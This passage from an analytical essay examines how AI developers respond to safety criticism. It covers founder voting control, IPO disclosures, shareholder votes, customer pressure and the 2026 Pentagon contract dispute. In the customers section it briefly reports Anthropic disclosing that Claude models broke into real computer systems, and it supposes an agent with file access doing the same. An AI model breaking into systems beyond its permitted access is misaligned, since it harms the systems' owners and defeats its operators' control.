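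The 14-day wait is less dramatic than the training delay but may matter more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of both for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much slower pace. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. In Lifland's model, the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes to make compulsory would postpone it by about two months.

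Readers on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. A third thought that Anthropic could wait without much harm to its competitive position because OpenAI had recently slowed by about as much and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, the delay hurt Anthropic less than the same six weeks would have a year earlier.

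Amodei's denial rules out an incident as the cause, but not criticism. By November, critics had asked Anthropic to restore its old pause promise, and hundreds of its employees had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier." But Anthropic did not restore the promise, and the petition was addressed to the government. The 14-day wait is closer to what outsiders had proposed, since Lifland's group had already written about delays of this kind. It is plausible that critics supplied the idea, but the similarity does not show that they pressured Anthropic to adopt it.

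Amodei gives another motive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he presents the measures as a demonstration of principles that he wants Congress to write into law. He also hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a Race to the Top, in which, on his account, Anthropic uses its reputation to put pressure on them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

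Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Anthropic's method of pulling competitors toward better safety practices but doubts how well it works. Job candidates may cite safety only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic pulls competitors into a faster race toward superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

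### Musk and the missing safety team

Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In September 2026 he also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Yet xAI is not among the most responsive of the five companies, so a leader's belief in the danger is not enough to make a company responsive.

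In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who said xAI had let its safety team go and called safety there "a dead org." Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety," and that this was better than "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders." He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

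This reply has a serious argument behind it. The engineers who build a system know its weaknesses best, and they may take less care if they expect another department to catch their mistakes. A safety team that cannot stop a release may only make other people's decisions look more responsible. OpenAI closed Leike's safety team after he resigned in protest. Musk could say that he is at least not pretending, whereas a company that wanted only to calm its critics could hire a safety team and ignore it, much as boycotted firms advertise their good works.

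Mowshowitz replies that Musk has his facts wrong, since Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has groups for flight safety and mission assurance. Security and cost control are everyone's job too, he argues, yet companies still employ specialists in both. He considers rockets a poor comparison because everyone can see one explode, whereas a chatbot could help someone plan an attack without its developer ever finding out, so someone has to look for such problems. He adds that if safety departments lack power, companies can give them more.

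Former employees' accounts also make it hard to believe that everyone at xAI was working on safety. One told The Verge that engineers put their work straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed it. Bloomberg describes a lawsuit alleging that xAI fired Devin Kim for raising safety concerns, which was part of his job if safety was everyone's job.

Even a token department might have made xAI more responsive to criticism, as social responsibility committees seem to have done for the firms that McDonnell, King and Soule studied. Whatever his reasons, Musk prefers not to have one, which leaves critics without that way to influence the company.

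Musk's view of the danger may explain why he resists these critics while sharing their fear. He told Patel that humans will not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He thinks the best they can do is give it good values, above all a commitment to the truth and a curiosity that would make it want to see what becomes of humanity. He could therefore see people who restrict what a chatbot may say as part of the problem, which would fit the former employee's remark about safety and censorship. Mowshowitz doubts that a curious machine would find it most interesting to leave people alone. He also suspects that Musk thinks about the risk in ways that let him justify what he is already doing.

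### Doubters at Meta

Meta's leaders dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible," and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued for years that language models lacked basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world. He considered fears that such models would take over the world absurd, and thought engineers could make AI safe as the technology developed, as they had with aircraft.

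Meta has since moved closer to what its critics want on testing and disclosure, and its grade in the AI Safety Index improved in 2026. By then LeCun had left, and Wang and other senior researchers who share some of the critics' fears were running Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg had acknowledged in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

But Zuckerberg still worries more about who will control AI than about whether anyone can control it. In July 2026 he argued that giving everyone a powerful AI would protect the world from domination by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He could see a joint slowdown run by the leading laboratories as the concentration of power he fears. Meta therefore seems to have changed more because of the people it hired and its more powerful models than because Zuckerberg changed his mind. A company can become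 more receptive to some safety criticism while its chief executive still rejects the critics' main argument.

### How far belief in the danger predicts concessions

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not. The three signatories' companies have since led the AI Safety Index and Meta has trailed them, as one would expect if leaders' beliefs made companies more careful. But xAI ranks last among the five companies, and the top three have all weakened their earlier pledges on pausing, neither of which fits this pattern.

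A leader who believes that AI is very dangerous can have a reason to keep building it. One of the readers who discussed Amodei's delay on LessWrong illustrated this with rough numbers. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Let q be the probability that Anthropic gets there first if it keeps going. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

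0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.2q

If Anthropic stops, the chance is 0.6. Continuing is better for any q above zero, even though Anthropic's own success would still carry a 20% risk of disaster.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that Anthropic's presence in the race leaves the other numbers unchanged. If one more fast competitor makes everybody hurry, and this lowers both chances by 5 percentage points, continuing gives 0.55 + 0.2q, which beats stopping only if q is greater than 0.25. Lifland's group sees options besides racing and giving up altogether. It wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei and these critics agree that the danger is grave but disagree about what rivals would do if a leading developer stopped.

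A leader's view of what makes AI dangerous is a better guide to how the company responds to criticism than how strongly the leader warns about the danger. Amodei fears that authoritarian states or careless competitors will take the lead, so he accepts criticism of Anthropic's security more readily than demands that it stop development unilaterally. Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that an industry-funded body under federal supervision should test models before release, and Altman wants the government to control the tools for slowing AI development. Both proposals leave the hardest decisions to someone outside the company, so either man can agree with critics that development may need to slow down while waiting for others to arrange it.

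A leader's beliefs are least useful for predicting how a company will respond when meeting a demand would mean losing its competitive position. They are more useful when a request is easy to meet and fits the leader's own account of the danger, as outside review of the Risk Reports did at Anthropic. A safety department would also have been easy for xAI to maintain, but Musk considers such departments a sham, so his fear of AI gave him no reason to keep one.

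## Founder control and investors

A chief executive's beliefs shape a company only as long as nobody overrules them. At most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Investors who expect carelessness to cost them money could therefore put strong pressure on a company to respond to safety criticism, but they have little of this power over the leading AI developers. Musk and Zuckerberg each have founder control, meaning enough voting power or formal authority to overrule the other owners and the board. At the other three companies, a pair of founders, a foundation or a trust chooses most of the directors.

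### Shares with unequal votes

A company can issue two kinds of shares with the same claim on its profits but different numbers of votes. At Meta and SpaceX, the public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 15 of them, all Class B shares with ten votes each. The other 85 shares have one vote each. The founder owns 15% of the company but has 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%. More generally, if nobody else owns Class B shares, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares has a majority when 10f > 1 − f, or f > 1/11. The founder can therefore sell all but a tenth of the company and still win any majority vote.

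Large investors have fought dual-class share structures for years but keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%.

### Who can overrule whom

The table shows who chooses most of each company's directors and how much of the company they own.

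| Company | Who chooses most directors | Their share of general votes | Their share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | Under 20% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.9% | Under 20% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | 79% to 85% | About 42% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all directors | 26% |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None (the founders have 50.1%) | None |

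The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has no comparable power at Alphabet, so Page and Brin could overrule him on any question.

Musk's position is the most secure. He had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it went public, according to the Miami Herald. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which officials who oversee investment funds put his control at 79% and complained that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he would have to vote against himself. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Even if Musk lost his majority of the general votes, he could choose most of the directors as long as he held most of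 the Class B shares.

No founder has such power at OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

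Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which should make him more independent. But formal authority can fail when used, as it did in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Nobody has yet tested whether OpenAI's directors could stop a release that Altman, the staff and the investors all wanted.

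Anthropic divides control between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes however many shares the company sells, and they use it to elect the other three directors. Dario Amodei lacks founder control in the strict sense because he needs most of his co-founders to agree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if the founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

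The trust is weaker than its power over the board suggests. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

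Anthropic's four trustees in October were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they would govern a company well but are not an AI safety body. A critic who wanted Anthropic to stop a training run might find them no easier to convince than the founders.

### Shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet

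Investors who cannot elect directors can still put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, but a large vote in favor can embarrass a board. Meta's shareholders voted on ten investor proposals in May 2026, and all of them failed, according to Barchart.

Zuckerberg's votes make it hard to see how Meta's other shareholders voted. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov, recalculates the results without his votes.

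| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Link executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

These figures imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes, more than his 60.8% of the voting power, because many other shareholders did not vote. Without his support, a proposal could have received at most about 31%. The one-vote-per-share proposal came close to that maximum.

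The AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Other shareholders cast two-thirds of their votes against the more popular proposal and nearly four-fifths against the one on chatbots. They were willing to oppose management over how Meta is governed. Without Zuckerberg's votes, one director, John Elkann, would have received only 44.6% support after missing more board meetings than most of his colleagues. These shareholders were evidently less worried about AI, or less convinced that a report would help.

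The result at Alphabet was similar. A proposal on the use of outside data in AI received 12.3% of the vote. If Page and Brin opposed it and every other shareholder voted, it received about 26% of the 47.1% of votes that Page and Brin did not hold (12.3 ÷ 47.1). The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some shareholders never vote. A proposal to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI received only 3.7%.

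Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is also falling. Glass Lewis found that it averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals changed from year to year, so the decline does not prove that investors became less concerned. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless somebody has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

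None of these proposals asked a company to delay a model or publish its tests for dangerous capabilities. The most popular one came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and concerned unethical or improper use of other people's data. Investors might be more willing to support a proposal about catastrophic risk, although the weak support for the audit committee proposal at Alphabet gives some reason to doubt it.

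### The SpaceX offering

Investors have more influence before they buy shares, because a company that wants their money has to answer their questions. SpaceX was the first company that owned a major AI developer to go through this process, and that developer, xAI, was already notorious for its safety record.

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. On April 23, 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported that SpaceX had warned in a draft prospectus that investigations into sexualized images made with Grok could lead to lawsuits, liability and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past." The reporters could not tell whether all of SpaceX might lose access or only xAI.

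The public version of SpaceX's IPO filing, released on May 20, named two of Grok's looser settings, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, as sources of regulatory and reputational risk. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) called the filing's disclosures about xAI among the most comprehensive inventories of regulatory risk from any large AI platform.

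SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that features its critics had attacked could harm the business, but it also described those features as part of what it was selling. The warning counts as disclosure on the scale of responses, though American law requires companies to disclose such risks. Disclosure also protects the company, since investors who were warned have a weaker legal case if the harm occurs.

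The litigation reserve was small relative to SpaceX's losses, which may explain why investors were not alarmed. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), about eight times the whole reserve. Investors willing to fund Musk's plans in space could treat Grok's legal trouble as a minor expense.

Before the sale, investor groups raised objections mainly about power and accounting. In their letter, the fund officials attacked Musk's voting rights. In May, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to check SpaceX's financial disclosures and make sure that its auditor was independent. The shares began trading on June 12 after a sale that raised $75 billion. The total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to sell more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at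 $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

Four days after the listing, SOC complained to the SEC again. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes SOC's letter, which objected that SpaceX had not told investors that most of xAI's founders left between February and late March, or that Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." SOC argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion at which the deal had valued it.

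The prospectus mentioned "changes in personnel" in general terms, which a careful reader might have connected with the news. SOC had little leverage, because it owned no SpaceX stock and SpaceX had already raised its money. SOC asked about the value of xAI's assets, so SpaceX could have fully satisfied it without making Grok safer.

Little in this sequence suggests that going public changed how xAI behaved. The company announced its main restrictions on sexualized images in January, during a worldwide scandal and months before the prospectus. The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found in February that Grok still made such images of people even after users warned that the subjects had not consented, and NBC News found in April that it was still producing them publicly. Musk may have wanted to fix the problem before selling shares, but the investigations are a simpler explanation for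 the January changes.

The offering may even have made xAI less open, if it is why xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Shareholders may also find it harder to press the company now that it is public. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law would let it ban many shareholder lawsuits and restrict many shareholder proposals, according to The Jerusalem Post, so its investors might never hold a vote like the one Meta's investors lost.

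### The offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Altman put the plan on hold. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) interprets this as a reaction to public alarm about AI. If so, critics helped delay one of the largest share sales in history, but the delay did not change how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

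A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish more information. Aprill observed that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed because the law requires it to reveal so little. But investors might demand weaker safeguards as a condition of buying shares. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to get a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement with it. The foundation's authority would then be open to negotiation when OpenAI most wanted investors' money.

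Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' votes were meant to help protect Anthropic's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. Investors still bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the banks' extra allotment, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

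Investors can still influence Anthropic by declining to give it more money. Mowshowitz estimated before the sale that the company had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. Revenue should pay for much of that, but Anthropic may need to borrow or sell shares again, and it would get worse terms if it had frightened investors. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other developers do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

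Amodei then went further than that reading suggested. He announced 11 days after the shares began trading that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares, but they could not vote him out.

### Control as protection from critics

The usual argument against founder control is that leaders whom nobody can dismiss have less reason to listen. At first glance, the developers' safety grades support this. Founders hold 50.1% of the votes at Anthropic, 52.9% at Alphabet, 60.8% at Meta and at least 79% at SpaceX. When the Future of Life Institute graded the four companies' AI work in July 2026, the grades fell as the founders' share of the votes rose, with Anthropic first and SpaceX's xAI last.

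This pattern is probably a coincidence. Anthropic's founders received their special share only in November, months after the institute published the grade, and OpenAI came second without a founder majority. A bare majority already wins most votes, so 79% should not protect a leader much better than 53%. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so chance alone would produce this exact order about 4% of the time.

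Control can also make it easier for founders to concede. Zuckerberg says Meta held Muse back for additional checks, and he could do that without worrying that impatient shareholders would replace him. Amodei's delay is a clearer example because Anthropic had only recently raised money from the public. His delay does not prove that the founders' votes were necessary, since ordinary boards also tolerate delays of a few weeks. Altman had no such votes when he quickly conceded over OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024.

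Extra votes protect a founder's job but not the founder's wealth. Reuters reported before SpaceX's offering that the company hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion. At that price, a 1% fall in the shares would cost Musk more than $7 billion. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, so a 1% fall from the offering price would cost each of them about $200 million. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. If fear of losing money made leaders respond to criticism, Musk would be the most responsive.

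A leader who can make a concession alone can usually withdraw it alone. Anthropic's public shareholders could not have prevented the training delay and could not stop Amodei from ending it early. OpenAI's arrangement is less flexible because the safety committee's power to halt a release is part of a written agreement with California's attorney general. Altman cannot cancel that power alone, although the committee must still be willing to use it.

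## Consumers, business customers and government buyers

Customers can hurt a developer by buying from a competitor instead, even when its founders can outvote every other shareholder. Whether safety criticism leads customers to switch depends on how much they can find out about the developer's safety work and how easily they can leave.

### What buyers know and how easily they can switch

Consumers see how a chatbot behaves and what the news reports about its maker, but few will read a system card. They stay out of habit rather than because of a long contract, so they can leave within minutes. A departing user mainly loses what the chatbot has learned about them, and by March 2026 Anthropic had a tool for importing such memories into Claude.

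Business customers can test a model on their own work and negotiate over price and data before they sign. Once they have built software around a model, replacing it takes time and money. PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that customers who spent $100 one year would together spend $140 the next, even after some had left. Still, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Customers there can often try another company's model without finding a new supplier.

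A government department can negotiate like any large customer, but it can also use the law against a company that turns it down.

### Who pays each developer

Businesses provide more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. About 11,900 customers spend over $100,000 each (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The five largest accounted for about a quarter of the roughly $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Replacing one of them over the same period would take about nine million subscribers paying $20 a month.

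OpenAI relies much more on the general public than Anthropic does. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Google's Gemini and 5.4% for Anthropic's Claude. Advertising brings in only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, and most of the rest comes from subscriptions and access to its models. A consumer protest could therefore affect OpenAI more easily than Anthropic, though OpenAI loses little revenue from each person who leaves.

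Meta depends on advertising, so to cost it much money, someone alarmed by the Muse agent would have to give up Facebook or Instagram or persuade advertisers to leave, as campaigners have tried to do at both Facebook and X. Google is in a similar position.

xAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was about a fifth of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. Its owner has other customers to rely on, and those who launch satellites with SpaceX are unlikely to leave because of something Grok said.

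### What business customers seem to want

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In April it also passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to a count by the corporate card company Ramp.

Some business customers may have chosen Anthropic for its reputation for caution. But the main worry in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) was cost. A consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, warned that businesses could switch to cheaper models, some of which he considered just as good.

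Performance matters as well. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many customers only moved from one Claude model to the next, but customers who upgrade this quickly would probably also notice a better model from a competitor.

Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. In the same quarter, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, which may have put off some buyers. But the slowdown is poor evidence of a safety backlash because it has so many other possible causes. Mowshowitz mentions customers' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra model and problems with how long Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable model.

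A customer's worry about data retention is separate from safety criticism, such as the concern that a model could help someone build a weapon. A bank that asks how long a developer keeps its prompts is protecting its own confidential information, and it would ask the same about its data if it were buying accounting software. Businesses also want reliable models whether or not they fear a catastrophe. A developer can satisfy these customers by improving its service, without addressing the safety criticism.

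Business customers have a selfish reason to care about safety when a model's misbehavior could harm them. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files, for example, has reason to care whether the agent breaks into computers. Showing that businesses care about safety beyond this would require examples of customers leaving over a danger that threatened only other people, and sales figures can't provide those.

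Enforcing safety rules can also cost a developer money. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. On revenue of $33 billion, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A developer that enforced such rules perfectly would forgo this revenue.

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept these two limits. It had been the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

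Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he objected mainly that current models were too unreliable. He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully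 autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defense. He had offered to help make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude and to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

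The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military. But the two sides defined surveillance differently, and a promise to obey the law would still allow the military to analyze purchased data. They also disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to prohibit lawful military uses. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last offer included legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards "at will," according to Fortune (2026).

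Employees of Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, their employers' rival, in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided." It asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, and warned that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories gave their names. The total later reached nearly 900. On February 27, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

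That day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI argued that it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract. The contract allowed the military to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," the kind of term Anthropic had rejected. It also listed laws and policies that restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons.

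OpenAI also relied on technical controls. The Pentagon could use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI would run software to block forbidden requests, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that these measures protected the public better than a usage policy alone. She said Anthropic had removed some of the usual safeguards from its classified models and relied mostly on its contract. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic expected too much of contracts, because the military would always have some say in how to interpret them.

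This argument is reasonable because a supplier may never learn that a customer has broken a written promise on a classified network, whereas a filter can stop a request immediately. But a filter can only enforce limits that OpenAI has a right to enforce. If the contract permits a use that critics consider mass surveillance, the Pentagon could object when the filter blocks it.

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes a dispute over what the contract guaranteed. OpenAI said that naming the laws in the contract would hold the Pentagon to the current rules even if Congress changed them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed that this seemed true of the surveillance laws, but not of the Pentagon's own policies on weapons, which it can rewrite at any time. He added that outsiders could not judge the limits properly without the full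 contract, which OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, dismissed the added restrictions as "window dressing."

### The amendment

Critics kept asking about purchased data. During a public question session that weekend, Mulligan replied that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." By Monday, March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on language that covered such data.

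The new text bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information it has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. The two sides had not signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

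In a message to employees that he also posted publicly, Altman wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the conflict between the government and the industry, but the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy." He apologized mostly for the timing and communication, and did not say the original contract had been unsafe.

The amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract is a partial concession. It closed the gap that Anthropic had worried about most, and Bullock called it a significant improvement. But it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that it had collected information about Americans by accident while pursuing a foreign target. The Pentagon could also argue that the words "consistent with applicable laws" mean the clause forbids only what is already illegal. OpenAI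 could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it might have trouble finding out that this had happened.

The amendment did not address autonomous weapons. The original contract bars the military from letting OpenAI's system direct such weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this clause might prevent little. OpenAI's main answer was that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and the contract allowed only cloud use. That limit is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but a weapon with a reliable link might still take instructions from the cloud.

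### What moved OpenAI

Criticism almost certainly caused the amendment. The new language addressed a specific complaint within three days, no new law required it, and OpenAI had just said it could not offer that kind of protection. Altman himself approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to rework the contract.

It is harder to tell which critics mattered most. Users left one-star reviews, and protesters covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices with chalk graffiti. But Kahn thought the company aimed part of its publicity effort at its own employees, many of whom had signed the letter supporting Anthropic. One researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Staff also wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract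 and advise them. Researchers are harder to replace than users, so the employees probably had at least as much influence as the public.

OpenAI also risked little by making this concession. The Pentagon had just expelled Anthropic, whose models it used on classified networks, and needed a replacement, so it had reason to accommodate OpenAI. It had also insisted publicly that it did not want to spy on Americans, so refusing to put that in writing would have been awkward. One Pentagon official cited the new language as proof that the quarrel with Anthropic had never been about surveillance. Demanding a binding limit on weapons might have lost OpenAI the contract, because it would have revived the argument over whether a supplier can restrict lawful military operations.

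Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, told its employees to assume by default that the company had "caved and framed it as not caving." He was writing about the original contract, and the amendment partly supports him, because OpenAI would have had little to add if that contract had already secured the same protection as Anthropic's terms.

### Whether users stayed away

American users removed the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday, February 28, than on the day before. This widely reported figure comes from Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a report for the market research firm Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose by 775% that day. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's American app store a month earlier, reached first place, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time.

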